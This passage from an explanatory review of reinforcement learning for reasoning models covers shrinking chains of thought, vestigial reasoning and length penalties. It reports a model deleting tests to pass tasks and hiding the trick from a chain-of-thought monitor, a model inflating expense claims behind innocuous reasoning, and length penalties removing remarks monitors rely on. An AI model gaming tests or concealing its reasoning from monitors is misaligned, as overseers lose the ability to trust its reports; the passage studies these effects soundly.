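Pooling the chains from all the proof problems hid this pattern and gave a slightly positive correlation. The correlation within each problem is the one that matters for training, because the algorithm, a close relative of GRPO, compares each chain only with others for the same prompt. Under the plain probability, the correlation within MATH problems was slightly positive, which is consistent with the lack of a dip in those runs.

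Before reinforcement learning, the model also predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after its own chain of thought. This may be because its training data rarely included such answers after a block of reasoning, or because the chain put too much text between the question and the answer.

The researchers then tried to keep the chain alive in three ways:

- **A stronger drift penalty.** This held the model closer to its starting point and preserved longer chains, but the reference answers became less probable.
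- **A penalty for short chains.** Each token missing below a minimum length of 100 to 500 tokens lowered the reward. The researchers set the size of the penalty to cancel roughly what the model had gained from shortening its chain in the first 40 steps. The chains stayed longer, again at the cost of worse predictions.
- **A warm start.** Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama to predict reference proofs after chains that it had written itself, without training it on the chains. The chains still shrank later, but they settled at about 100 to 200 tokens. The model then did about as well as supervised fine-tuning and no better.

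The warm start is the most informative of these because it removes a handicap rather than rewarding the model for writing. It supports the idea that an unfamiliar format caused the collapse, but the reasoning chains that survived added almost nothing.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two explanations for that. Long chains may take longer to learn, since a single reward for hundreds of tokens gives little information about which of them helped. But they note that this doesn't explain why the plain probability caused no dip on mathematics, and that if it were right, a penalty for short chains should have worked. They also suggest that a model can do hidden reasoning in its forward passes while it produces a long answer, but that a short answer involves too few passes for this. They left testing this second explanation on datasets with answers of intermediate length for later work.

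A simpler explanation seems at least as likely, which is that a chain would largely duplicate the working already in the proof. When the program scores a reference proof, the model predicts each token given all the earlier tokens of the proof. In the mathematics data, by contrast, the researchers had removed the worked solutions and kept only the final answers, so working could appear only in the chain.

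### JEPO and the case for longer training

An earlier study reached a more favourable result on proofs. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, introduced Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimization (JEPO), which scores a group of $n$ chains together by the logarithm of their average probability:

$$\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z_i)$$

The average is inside the logarithm, so one good chain can make up for several bad ones. In the invented example above, a group of four chains scores −1.35 on average by this formula, higher than the −2.30 for four direct answers. As $n$ grows, the formula approaches the logarithm of the model's overall probability of giving the reference answer.

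Tang, Wang and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on proofs from the same source. At both sizes, models trained with JEPO predicted unseen proofs better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning for the same number of passes through the data, and the advantage lasted. The researchers describe the chains for proofs as high-level outlines, which suggests that some reasoning survived. An outline could also help predict a proof, because it shows where the proof is going, which may not be clear from the earlier lines.

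JEPO's formula can't explain the difference between the studies, because Kwiatkowski and colleagues also ran JEPO on proofs, and their chains fell to 34 tokens for Llama and 14 for Qwen. They used smaller models, 8 prompts per update instead of 64 or 128, a learning rate 25 times as high and, by their own estimate, about a tenth of the training time. Their main runs on proofs also had no drift penalty, while Tang, Wang and colleagues used a weak one and a large penalty for badly formatted responses. Any of these differences could have kept the chains in Tang, Wang and colleagues' study in place long enough to become useful. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning also somewhat favors JEPO, which generates four chains per prompt and so uses more computation in each pass through the data.

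Tang, Wang and colleagues found that the supervised part of the update needed a large weight for proofs and a small one for short mathematical answers. They suspect that with a large weight on short answers, the model memorizes the reference answer and learns to produce it even after a poor chain of thought, which would make the chain irrelevant.

### Visual tasks

Written reasoning seems to help little with many questions about images. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not To Think*, used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that accepts images, in two ways. In the first, the prompt asked for thinking before the answer, and the reward had a format term and a correctness term. In the second, the prompt asked for the answer alone, and only an output identical to the correct answer earned the reward.

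When the thinking version learned to classify images, response length fell sharply at certain training steps, just as the accuracy reward rose markedly. The format reward kept the tags in place, but the model put very little between them. Responses from Yu and colleagues' audio model similarly shrank almost to nothing.

Across eleven classification datasets, the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 84.4% after training without thinking and 81.3% after training with it. Training without thinking was also much faster, taking 94 minutes instead of 1,587 on ImageNet. The next table shows accuracy on other tasks. CVBench tests how well a model counts objects and judges positions and distances, and PuzzleVQA contains visual puzzles.

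| Test | 2B, thinking | 2B, direct | 7B, thinking | 7B, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 70.4% | 76.8% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| PuzzleVQA | 52.5% | 70.9% | 66.6% | 80.7% |
| MathVista | 44.9% | 48.8% | 64.6% | 59.1% |
| MathVision | 16.5% | 13.5% | 21.7% | 18.1% |

Thinking helped only on the two mathematics benchmarks, MathVista and MathVision, and the larger model gained from it on both. The 2-billion-parameter model gained on MathVision and on the word problems within MathVista, which need calculation, but most of its chains were trivial text that contributed nothing to the answer. It is more surprising that thinking didn't help on the puzzles, since they appear to need reasoning. Li, Zhong and colleagues suggest that the puzzles call for visual reasoning and that putting them into words misleads the model, or that even the larger model isn't yet good enough at them to benefit.

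Further experiments separated the effect of thinking during training from its effect at test time. Giving the thinking-trained models an empty thinking block at test time improved their results on CVBench and the puzzles, so some of the harm came from the reasoning chains. These models still did much worse than models trained on direct answers. In another version, the model gave its answer first and explained it afterwards. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on PuzzleVQA from 66.6% to 80.5%, almost as high as with direct answers. An explanation that follows the answer can't influence it, so having to answer after a chain had held the model back.

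Other studies of classification and visual tasks report similar results. *GenCLS++* (2025) reports that response length fluctuated and sometimes dropped rapidly during reinforcement learning for text classification, and that written rationales brought no benefit. In *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* (2025), Chen et al. found that adding a reward for thinking more could help on complicated visual tasks and hurt on simple ones. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) cites such results and adopts training without thinking as its method for recognizing objects.

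A model may not learn on its own to skip its reasoning. *Think or Not?* (2025) tested a 3-billion-parameter model on smartphone-control tasks and found that 52.1% of answers stayed correct without thinking and another 14.5% were correct only without it. But when told it could skip thinking on simple questions, the model still wrote out its full reasoning. The researchers had to teach it to skip thinking with supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning could make use of the option.

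### Structural mechanics

Reasoning seems more likely to help with engineering calculations. In *OraclePhys*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B written descriptions of steel building frames under a sideways load and asked it to rank the storeys by how much they deform. A finite-element solver, a standard program for such calculations, supplied the correct rankings. The test frames were taller than any in the training data, and the main score was how often the model named the storey that deforms most.

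After supervised fine-tuning on direct answers, the model could no longer use its thinking mode, and every attempt hit the token limit without closing the thinking block. The researchers restored the mode by training on 4,000 automatically written rationales of about 170 tokens each, which listed the relevant features of the frame and then gave the verdict. They then applied the same amount of reinforcement learning to this model, with thinking, and to its predecessor, without thinking.

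The model that thought before answering scored 0.707, and the one that answered directly scored 0.760. This difference of eight frames out of 150 was not statistically significant ($p = 0.27$, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.133 to +0.027 for thinking minus direct). It also does not show that thinking did harm, because restoring the thinking mode had already lowered accuracy from 0.747 to 0.673 when the model answered directly, a larger loss than the final gap. The safest reading is that these chains made no detectable difference. However, they came from a template, and a model that had developed its own way of working through a frame might have gained more.

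The chains also stayed at about 170 tokens throughout reinforcement learning. The loss didn't divide by response length, a step that can cause length to drift, and the reward didn't favor longer or shorter responses.

### Chains that may be left over from training

The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* calls a reasoning chain vestigial when it persists without helping, like an organ that has lost its function through evolution. Its author had expected reinforcement learning to make every token of a chain useful, but came to think that many of them are leftovers.

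The main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The reward secretly follows a simple rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. The argument runs as follows:

1. At the start the model writes a chain about income, debts and so on, and then decides. Some of its decisions fit the secret rule by chance.
2. The update reinforces everything in those rollouts, including remarks that had no influence on the decision.
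3. The model gradually picks up the rule. It may write the applicant's nationality in the chain and act on it, or it may read the nationality from the application in the forward pass that produces the decision.
4. Once it can do the latter reliably, chains that mention nationality earn no more than chains that don't. The reward then stops favouring them.
5. Nothing in the reward favours deleting the chain either, so the model keeps whatever style of chain it had when learning levelled off.

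Whether the model first learns to use the rule explicitly or internally thus depends on how often the base model wrote out correct reasoning and how hard the rule is to apply in one forward pass. The author uses this to explain an Anthropic finding on questions whose answers had leaked into the prompt. Reinforcement learning made models somewhat more likely to mention the leak in their chains of thought, but the improvement soon stopped.

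Andy Arditi, who had built the loan experiment with colleagues, tested the idea by making the trained model begin its reply with the recommendation. The model followed the secret rule 99.5% of the time with its usual chain of thought. Without it, the model followed the rule 73.6% of the time under the original prompt, which still asked for an analysis, and 81.3% of the time under a prompt that asked only for the recommendation.

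Arditi concludes that the model can mostly do without the chain and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format, but the result supports a weaker claim. The model chooses between two options, so if about half of the applications deserve approval, guessing alone would score 50%. On that assumption, a model would score 81.3% by reaching the correct answer in 63% of cases and guessing in the rest. The test also doesn't show whether the chain influences the decision when it is present, since Arditi removed the chain instead of altering it.

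Better support comes from two rules about net income that Arditi and colleagues also tested. One rewarded approving applicants with a positive net income, and the other reversed this by rewarding approval of those with a negative one. A model that brings up income will usually argue that more is better, which leads to the right decision under the first rule and the wrong one under the reversed rule. Across their experiments, training tended to increase mentions of an attribute when using it had initially correlated with correct decisions, and to suppress them when it had correlated with wrong ones. Under the reversed rule, chains that ignored or downplayed income survived because they didn't argue for the wrong decision. Training keeps such a chain because it correlates with reward, even if the model never uses it.

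The post's last example is more speculative, as its author says. OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by deleting the tests. When rewarded only for passing, the model briefly said in its chains that it would delete them. When a monitor also penalized any mention of the trick, the model wrote long chains that looked like honest attempts at a solution, with only a vague phrase before the deletion at the end. On the vestigial account, the model was still writing the long attempts it used to write before giving up and cheating, and the monitor had removed the explicit statements that could have replaced them.

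Among several objections in the comments, one reader asked why the long attempt should persist under the monitor but not in the other run, since a vague phrase followed by deletion would be just as short as an openly stated plan. The author answered that a model may be inclined to start its chain of thought with some obvious plan, and conceded that the two runs might have diverged by chance.

The same reader pointed out that many problems, such as a twenty-line proof, are too long to solve in a single forward pass. The author agreed, but expected a partial version of the effect, in which a model that could do five steps at a time still writes out all twenty. Another commenter doubted that useless reasoning would last when training rewards only outcomes and strongly discourages length, and when the test inputs resemble the training inputs. The author agreed that a length penalty would probably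 remove it, and thought the loan model would then stop writing chains.

A third commenter reported a case that fits the argument better than the loan test does. A model filing expense claims learned to inflate the amounts while its reasoning still looked innocuous, and it kept inflating the amounts after the commenter scrambled or deleted the reasoning. The report is informal and includes no figures. The same commenter had not been able to produce such behaviour in a task that required planning.

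Li, Zhong and colleagues had also found reasoning chains that seem detached from the answer. They used GPT-4o to extract the answer each chain reached and compared it with the model's final answer. The two sometimes disagreed, more often in puzzles than in classification. When they disagreed, the final answer was right much more often than the chain's, so the model must have relied on something other than the conclusion it had just written.

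### Does the two-route model predict these cases?

In the two-route model, the gradient on reasoning has the same sign as $r-d$, the average reward with a chain minus the average without one. In all of these cases $r-d$ was probably small or negative, because the model could get about as much reward by answering immediately. It may need only a few forward passes to produce a label, a loan decision or the next line of a proof already in its context.

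In the clearest test, Li, Zhong and colleagues prompted models to judge whether a problem needed thinking, and either choice could earn the format reward. The models started with a mixture of thinking and direct answers and ended up using one mode for a whole task. On mathematics, the smaller model settled on direct answers and the larger one on thinking. These choices match the sign of $r-d$ on MathVista for both models, but on MathVision thinking was better for the smaller model too. The values of $r$ and $d$ come from separate models at the end of training, so this isn't a prediction made from the base model. The experiment does show that the choice can depend on the model's ability as well as on the task.

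For proofs, the starting measurements do predict the outcome. The untrained model's log-probability was higher without a chain than with one, so the chain should shrink, and it did. The warm start reduced the chain's disadvantage, and its length then levelled off with no gain or loss in reward, as expected when $r$ and $d$ are close.

The simplest version of the model holds $r$ and $d$ fixed, so it cannot explain the recovery on mathematics. There, $r$ must have risen during training until reasoning became worthwhile. This was possible only because the chains had become shorter without disappearing, so the language model kept training on them. On proofs, almost no reasoning was left to train on, which may be why Tang, Wang and colleagues got a different result from prolonged training with small updates.

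The steady 170 tokens in *OraclePhys* match the two-route model's prediction for equal $r$ and $d$. The loan model is harder to classify. If its forced accuracy is a fair estimate of $d$, then $r-d$ is still at least 18 percentage points and the reward alone would preserve the chain. The chain is vestigial only if the drop in accuracy comes from the unfamiliar format. A short round of training on direct answers could settle this. If accuracy returned to 99.5% within a few updates, the model could probably already apply the rule without its chain.

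## What happens when short responses are rewarded

A length penalty encourages a model to drop a chain of thought that makes no difference to its answers, because every unnecessary token lowers the reward. A reward for correctness alone does not have this effect. Developers mostly add a length penalty to save computing time, hoping to lose little accuracy. The results depend on how much the reward depends on length relative to correctness, and on whether the model ever produces the kind of short response that the reward favours.

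### A penalty relative to other correct responses

The simplest penalty subtracts a small fixed amount from the reward for each token. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* does roughly this by discounting the reward, as in Hanna and Corrado's corridor. A correct 10,000-token solution to a hard problem then loses far more reward than a correct 500-token solution to an easy one, even if neither contains a wasted step.

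Arora and Zanette avoid this by comparing each correct response only with the other correct responses to the same prompt. If a response has $n$ tokens, and the correct responses have a mean length of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\dfrac{n-\mu}{s}\right) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which rises from 0 to 1, so the penalty never exceeds $\alpha$. Since $\alpha$ is below 1, a correct response of any length gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

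Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and the model generates three correct rollouts of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens, and one incorrect rollout of 3,000. The correct rollouts have a mean length of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 408. The shortest is 1.22 standard deviations below the mean, and $\sigma(-1.22)$ is 0.227, so its reward is 1 − 0.1 × 0.227 = 0.977. Arora and Zanette calculate a rollout's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other rollouts, so the shortest has an advantage of 0.977 − (0.950 + 0.923 + 0)/3 = 0.353.

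| Rollout | Tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 0.977 | +0.353 |
| Correct | 1,000 | 0.950 | +0.317 |
| Correct | 1,500 | 0.923 | +0.280 |
| Wrong | 3,000 | 0 | −0.950 |

In this group, correctness affects the advantages much more than length does, so the update reinforces even the longest correct response. Without the wrong rollout, the three advantages would be +0.041, 0 and −0.041, and the update would make the longest response less likely. A plain correctness reward would give that all-correct group no influence on the update, so on problems that the model always solves, it can learn only to be briefer.

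Because the penalty is limited, it can also push a model towards direct answers only so far. If reasoned answers are correct with probability $r$, their average reward is more than $r(1-\alpha)$, while direct answers with accuracy $d$ have an average reward below $d$. Direct answers can therefore have the higher average reward only if $d > r(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $r = 0.9$, their accuracy would have to exceed 81%.

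Arora and Zanette also prove that, in an idealized setting, the best policy under this reward always gives the shortest correct response. The setting assumes that the network can assign any probabilities to the possible responses and that every prompt has at least one correct response. For a problem with a numerical answer, the shortest correct response is the number alone, so the theorem taken literally describes a model that never reasons. A real network falls far short of this optimum on problems that it can't solve in a few forward passes.

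### Savings on easy and hard problems

The experiments used two small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long chains of thought. Arora and Zanette trained both models on 3,200 mathematics problems for only 100 steps. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average token count and accuracy.

| Test | Before training | No penalty | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
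| GSM8K | 1,547 tokens, 92.0% | 1,271 tokens, 92.6% | 528 tokens, 90.3% | 133 tokens, 83.6% |
| MATH500 | 4,086 tokens, 93.2% | 3,416 tokens, 92.7% | 2,568 tokens, 91.0% | 1,678 tokens, 84.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,837 tokens, 56.3% | 11,800 tokens, 54.1% | 10,802 tokens, 53.0% | 8,798 tokens, 49.9% |

At $\alpha = 0.1$, token use fell by about 65% on GSM8K, 37% on MATH500 and 16% on AIME 2024, while accuracy fell by 1.7, 2.2 and 3.3 percentage points, respectively. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 3.3 points is one problem. The absolute savings ran in the opposite order, from about 1,000 tokens per problem on GSM8K to about 2,000 on AIME.

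Arora and Zanette suggest that models waste a larger share of their responses on easy problems. Asked for 1 + 1, the original model filled more than a page with number lines, Roman numerals and the Peano axioms. After training with the strongest penalty, $\alpha = 0.4$, it still wrote a short chain of reasoning, though the problem surely needs no working. It identified the two numbers, added them and stated the sum.

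The penalty accounts for only part of the reduction in length. Training without it also shortened the 7B model's responses, which Arora and Zanette attribute to the loss formula's division by length. Compared with that run, training with the penalty made responses 58% shorter on GSM8K, 25% shorter on MATH500 and 8% shorter on AIME 2024. For the 1.5B model, training without a penalty lengthened GSM8K responses from 705 tokens to 1,108 and raised accuracy from 79.7% to 85.9%. With the penalty at $\alpha = 0.1$, responses averaged 788 tokens and accuracy was 84.0%. Those responses were longer than before training, but 29% shorter than after training without the penalty.

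### Asking for a particular length

A penalty like this fixes the balance between length and accuracy during training. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose it afterwards. They added an instruction to each training prompt to think for a given number of tokens, drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. If $C$ is the correctness reward, $n^*$ the requested length and $n$ the actual one, the reward is

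$$R_{\text{exact}} = C - 0.0003\,|n^* - n|$$

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. The penalty also applies to wrong answers, so the model can learn to hit the target on problems it never solves. Finishing early lowers the reward too, so the model has to fill the requested length even when it needs fewer tokens.

A second version treats the request as a maximum:

$$R_{\text{max}} = C \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n^* - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

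The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer that uses exactly the allowed length earns 0.5, and one that finishes earlier earns more.

Aggarwal and Welleck started from DeepScaleR-Preview, the model whose responses had already become shorter under a correctness reward. They trained it for 700 steps with the exact version and then for 120 steps with the maximum version. On mathematics, average lengths were within about 3% of the requested length, but on other kinds of task the error was 20% to 40%. Each doubling of the length raised accuracy by about the same number of points.

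The model also learned to reason well in few tokens. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, it was 20 to 25 points more accurate than the same starting model under S1, a method that cuts the chain off at the limit. The maximum version averaged 46.2% on four mathematics benchmarks with 720 tokens per response, against 41.0% with 752 tokens for a Qwen model of similar size that doesn't reason at length. Many of the steps in the original chains were therefore unnecessary, but this is evidence only about short chains, since no training prompt asked for fewer than 100 tokens.

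Commercial models' effort levels offer users a similar choice in coarser steps. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Korean company Naver trained such control. Its developers first used ordinary reinforcement learning with checkable answers and then added L1's rewards. The prompt set a maximum of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. They used the exact version of these rewards for about 300 steps to teach the model to follow the number, and the maximum version for about 100 more to shorten the reasoning where possible. Moonshot AI has also reported using a length penalty in the reinforcement learning of Kimi k1.5, though Arora and Zanette note that its strength doesn't appear to be adjustable.

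An effort setting in a product isn't enough to show that the model was trained this way. A developer could also create one by fine-tuning on responses of different lengths, or by interrupting the chain of thought at a limit, as S1 does. This matters when reading the chains, because a model trained on budgets plans a shorter solution, while an interrupted model leaves a long one unfinished.

### Learning when to skip the thinking block

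So far, the model has always thought before answering. *AdaptThink* trains a model to decide, problem by problem, whether to think at all. The aim is to skip the thinking block as often as possible without losing accuracy, and turning this constraint into a reward gives the advantage

$$A = \delta k + C - \bar{C}_{\text{ref}}$$

where $k$ is 1 if the response skips the block and 0 if not, and $\bar{C}_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's accuracy on that problem. The bonus $\delta$ was 0.05 in the main runs. In the terms of the two-route model, skipping pays when $d + \delta > r$, with $d$ now the accuracy after an empty block.

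The bonus alone would have achieved nothing, because the starting models almost never skipped the thinking block. Rare direct answers face the same obstacle under a correctness reward. The researchers therefore forced half of the training rollouts to close the block at once and the other half to begin thinking. With ordinary GRPO, which samples from the model as it is, responses to MATH500 problems shrank only to about 3,500 tokens and then grew again. With forced sampling, they fell below 2,000 tokens.

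In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) supplied the missing prior before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on pairs of long and short responses to the same problems. Each response began with a special token marking it as long or short. During reinforcement learning, a correct short response received a reward of 1, a correct long response received $1-\gamma$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a wrong response received −1.

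Both methods led to more thinking on harder tests. The table gives the share of problems on which each trained model skipped long thinking.

| Test | *AdaptThink*, 7B | *AdaptThink*, 1.5B | Fang and colleagues, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.6% | 86.9% | 86.7% |
| MATH500 | 76.6% | 76.8% | 48.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.3% | 40.4% | 0% |

Few, if any, of these short responses give only an answer. When the 7B model skipped its thinking block, it still wrote solutions that averaged 426 tokens. The short responses that Fang and colleagues used for fine-tuning came from a model that explains its working in several hundred tokens.

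After training, the models used fewer tokens with little or no loss of accuracy. The 7B model in *AdaptThink* used 40% fewer tokens on average and gained 1.8 to 3.1 points on each test. The model of Fang and colleagues used about a third as many tokens on GSM8K with slightly higher accuracy, but lost 4.2 points on MATH500. On AIME 2024, it used the long mode every time, but its responses still fell from 18,063 tokens to 7,099 because the reward gradually shortened long-mode responses too.

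The smaller *AdaptThink* model skipped thinking on 40.4% of AIME problems, although before training thinking had more than doubled its accuracy there, from 14.0% to 29.4%. This is probably because the bonus doesn't depend on a correct answer. On a problem that the model fails either way, $r$ and $d$ are both zero, and skipping still earns the 0.05 bonus. The larger model fails fewer of these problems and skipped far fewer. When the researchers set the bonus to zero, the small model skipped thinking on only 0.2% of AIME problems, and its accuracy was 34.8% instead of 31.0%. A model may therefore skip reasoning because a problem is easy or because it would fail either way, and the share of skipped problems doesn't distinguish the two.

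Even with no bonus, the small model skipped the reasoning block on 70.4% of GSM8K problems and half of MATH500. Once forced sampling had trained it both with and without the block, a correctness reward alone was enough to make it skip the block on most easy problems.

A model that switches between short and long responses can also collapse into using only one mode. When Fang and colleagues used plain GRPO, long responses nearly vanished within 120 updates, even on hard problems. They attribute this to GRPO's division by response length, which weakens the update to the first token of a long response, where the model chooses its mode. Within a group of responses to one problem, the division can't reverse which mode is favored, because the two modes' advantages sum to zero and both updates therefore favor the same mode. But hard problems have longer responses, so the division reduces their influence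 on the choice of mode, which is partly shared across problems.

Giving the first token its own fixed weight prevented the collapse. Long responses then became more common at first, while they were more accurate, and rarer later as the short mode improved. When the weight was too high, the model switched to the long mode on a problem as soon as short responses failed, before training could improve them. The choice then reflected each mode's accuracy at the start of training, whereas a slower update would have let $d$ rise.

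### When the penalty is too strong

A length penalty can also make a model much less accurate, sometimes because of a detail that looks harmless. When Arora and Zanette divided their advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply. Their method leaves out this division.

In the earlier example, the three correct rollouts have rewards of 0.977, 0.950 and 0.923, with a standard deviation of only 0.022. Dividing by it turns the advantages into +1.22, 0 and −1.22, about thirty times their previous size. These values are the same for any positive $\alpha$, since a smaller penalty shrinks the differences and the standard deviation by the same factor. In the group with a wrong rollout, the advantages of the shortest and longest correct responses differ by only 0.13 after the same division. Normalization therefore makes the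 pressure for brevity strongest on problems that the model has fully learned, and the developer can't weaken it by lowering $\alpha$.

Demanding too much shortening can also cause collapse. *ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first looked at how much shorter a model's responses could be. Over the first 55 steps of training, the model's average response fell from about 8,000 tokens to 6,300, while the shortest correct response it had produced so far for each problem fell from about 5,500 tokens to 1,000.

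Bian and colleagues conclude that the model can already solve problems far more concisely than it usually does. The gap between its shortest correct responses and its average response length somewhat exaggerates this ability. The record for the shortest correct response would fall with repeated attempts even if the model never changed, and a single lucky guess can lower it. The average also includes wrong responses, which tend to be longer. Still, short correct solutions do appear in training, so a reward can reinforce them.

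Their reward uses the record as a target. A correct response earns 1 if it is at most 10% longer than the record for that problem, and a smaller amount, $r_{\text{pen}}$, if it is longer. A wrong response earns 0. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model at different values of $r_{\text{pen}}$.

| $r_{\text{pen}}$ | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4,636 tokens, 81.0% | 12,019 tokens, 27.9% |
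| 0.7 | 2,343 tokens, 84.8% | 7,557 tokens, 35.8% |
| 0.5 | 1,417 tokens, 82.2% | 5,350 tokens, 28.8% |
| 0.3 | 651 tokens, 70.4% | 2,781 tokens, 16.9% |
| 0 | 314 tokens, 43.6% | 1,510 tokens, 7.9% |

At $r_{\text{pen}} = 0$, a long correct response earned no more than a wrong one, and the model learned to write short responses that were mostly wrong. The two-route calculation predicts this. If only the shorter kind of response meets the target, it earns $d$ on average and the longer kind earns $r_{\text{pen}}\,r$. With $r_{\text{pen}} = 0$, the longer kind earns nothing, so the shorter kind has the higher average reward if it is ever right. The next table compares the rewards on a problem where the longer kind is right 80% of the time.

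| Reward | The shorter response can earn more if | For $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| *AdaptThink*, $\delta = 0.05$ | $d > r - \delta$ | $d > 0.75$ |
| Arora and Zanette, $\alpha = 0.1$ | $d > r(1-\alpha)$ | $d > 0.72$ |
| Arora and Zanette, $\alpha = 0.4$ | $d > r(1-\alpha)$ | $d > 0.48$ |
| Bian and colleagues, $r_{\text{pen}} = 0.5$ | $d > r_{\text{pen}}\,r$ | $d > 0.40$ |
| Bian and colleagues, $r_{\text{pen}} = 0$ | $d > r_{\text{pen}}\,r$ | $d > 0$ |

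Bian and colleagues chose 0.5 as their default, which avoided the collapse and cut tokens by 65.5% on average across five mathematics benchmarks, with a small gain in accuracy. The cut was 77.2% on the larger Qwen3-8B, whose MATH500 responses fell from 5,315 tokens to 756 while accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.2%. In the smaller model, words such as "wait" and "but" became about 79% less common, so hesitation and rechecking made up much of the removed text. The reduction again varied with difficulty, from 79.8% on the easiest level of MATH500 to 65.4% on the hardest.

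Rewarding short responses can lower accuracy, though, even when the trained model still beats the untrained one. The setting of 0.7 scored seven points higher on AIME 2024 than the default, with 41% more tokens. *AdaptThink* shows the same pattern, since its small model was most accurate with no bonus for skipping reasoning. In both cases reinforcement learning improved the model, but a stronger preference for short responses made the improvement smaller.

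In this study, dividing by the standard deviation did not cause a collapse and led to longer responses than Bian and colleagues' own method, which divides by the number of correct rollouts. The difference from Arora and Zanette's result probably lies in the reward. Arora and Zanette's penalty always ranks one correct response above another, whereas Bian and colleagues give every correct response that misses the target the same reward, $r_{\text{pen}}$. If every rollout is correct but too long, the advantages are zero and the model has no incentive to shorten its responses.

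### Why accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

If a strong penalty lowers accuracy and a mild one can raise it, there should be a best length in between. Nohara and colleagues looked for it by training many versions of three small models with penalties of different types and strengths. One was Arora and Zanette's. Another charges more per token on problems that the model usually solves:

$$R = C - \beta\, n \cdot \max(p,\ 1/G)$$

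where $p$ is the share of the $G$ rollouts that are correct. They then plotted accuracy against average length on four mathematics benchmarks and, for one model, two programming benchmarks.

In many of these plots, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then leveled off or declined. The decline was clearest for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where a version trained with a length penalty was more accurate at about half the length. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, whose unpenalized version did as well as the best penalized one or slightly better.

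The researchers also sampled many responses per problem and checked whether the most common answer was right. This score kept rising with response length, even at lengths where ordinary accuracy had stopped rising. An invented example with ten problems shows how both can happen.

| | Shorter responses | Longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| Problems whose most common answer is right | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
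| Accuracy on those problems | 90% | 65% |
| Accuracy on the other problems | 10% | 10% |
| Average accuracy | 58% | 54% |

With longer responses, the model can solve two more problems, but more of its responses to the problems it could already solve are wrong. Most of these wrong responses give different answers from one another, so the right answer remains the most common. Nohara and colleagues measured the share of responses that disagreed with the most common answer and found that it rose among the longest responses. In most cases it was also high among the shortest responses, where the model had not yet settled on an answer.

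The results don't establish why long responses scatter across different answers. *When More Is Less* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation, in which errors accumulate from step to step until an extra step does more harm than good. This would fit the results, since random errors rarely lead different responses to the same wrong answer.

The peak is hard to reconcile with the idea that a correctness reward finds the most useful length. The unpenalized run of Qwen3-4B-Base optimized only accuracy, yet it ended with lower test accuracy than runs that also penalized length. Updates on hard problems may have lengthened all responses, as the growth on already-solved questions in *Anti-Length Shift* suggests. If so, a mild penalty would correct the excess length.

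The best length also depends on how one uses the model. The intermediate length is best for a single attempt, but longer responses may be worth the extra computation for a majority vote over many attempts. However, shorter responses allow more votes for the same amount of computation. On AIME 2024, Bian and colleagues' original 1.5B model leveled off at 33.3% under majority voting, while their compressed version reached 50.0% with 512 responses per problem. The original had received none of their reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

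### Shorter chains and oversight

Developers also read chains of thought, or have another model read them, to notice when a model cheats or relies on something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect that chains will become less useful for this, though the paper states this only as an expectation. A remark such as "the prompt seems to hint at option B" helps a monitor, but once the model can use the hint without writing the remark, the remark only adds length. A length penalty then favors leaving it out, which a reward for correctness alone would not do.

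The LessWrong post *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL* looked more broadly for changes in behaviour in Qwen3-4B after training on mathematics problems with a penalty on long correct answers, much like Arora and Zanette's. The trained model was more inclined to be lazy and take shortcuts, and it refused tasks involving fraud or deception more often. The post reported no critically bad side effects overall. This result covers one small model, and a more capable one might have more to leave out of its chain of thought.

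## Why some reasoning remains on hard problems

Length penalties usually cut a smaller share of the tokens on hard problems than on easy ones, and the harshest penalties destroyed accuracy along with the reasoning. There are two possible reasons why hard problems still need reasoning. The network may be unable to compute the answer in one forward pass, in which case no training will let it answer directly. Or one pass could compute the answer, but training never finds the parameters for it, in which case better training could remove the reasoning. The curve of response length is the same in both cases, because direct answers keep failing and the model keeps its chain of thought.

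### Steps that depend on earlier steps

A prompt might list rotations to apply to an object and ask for its final orientation. The order matters, because turning the object forward and then right gives a different result from turning it right and then forward. Mathematicians call such a set of rotations a group, and the result of combining several rotations their product. As with parity, the obvious method is to keep a running product, which here is the orientation after each rotation. Each orientation follows from the previous one by a simple lookup, so $n$ rotations take $n$ lookups in a row.

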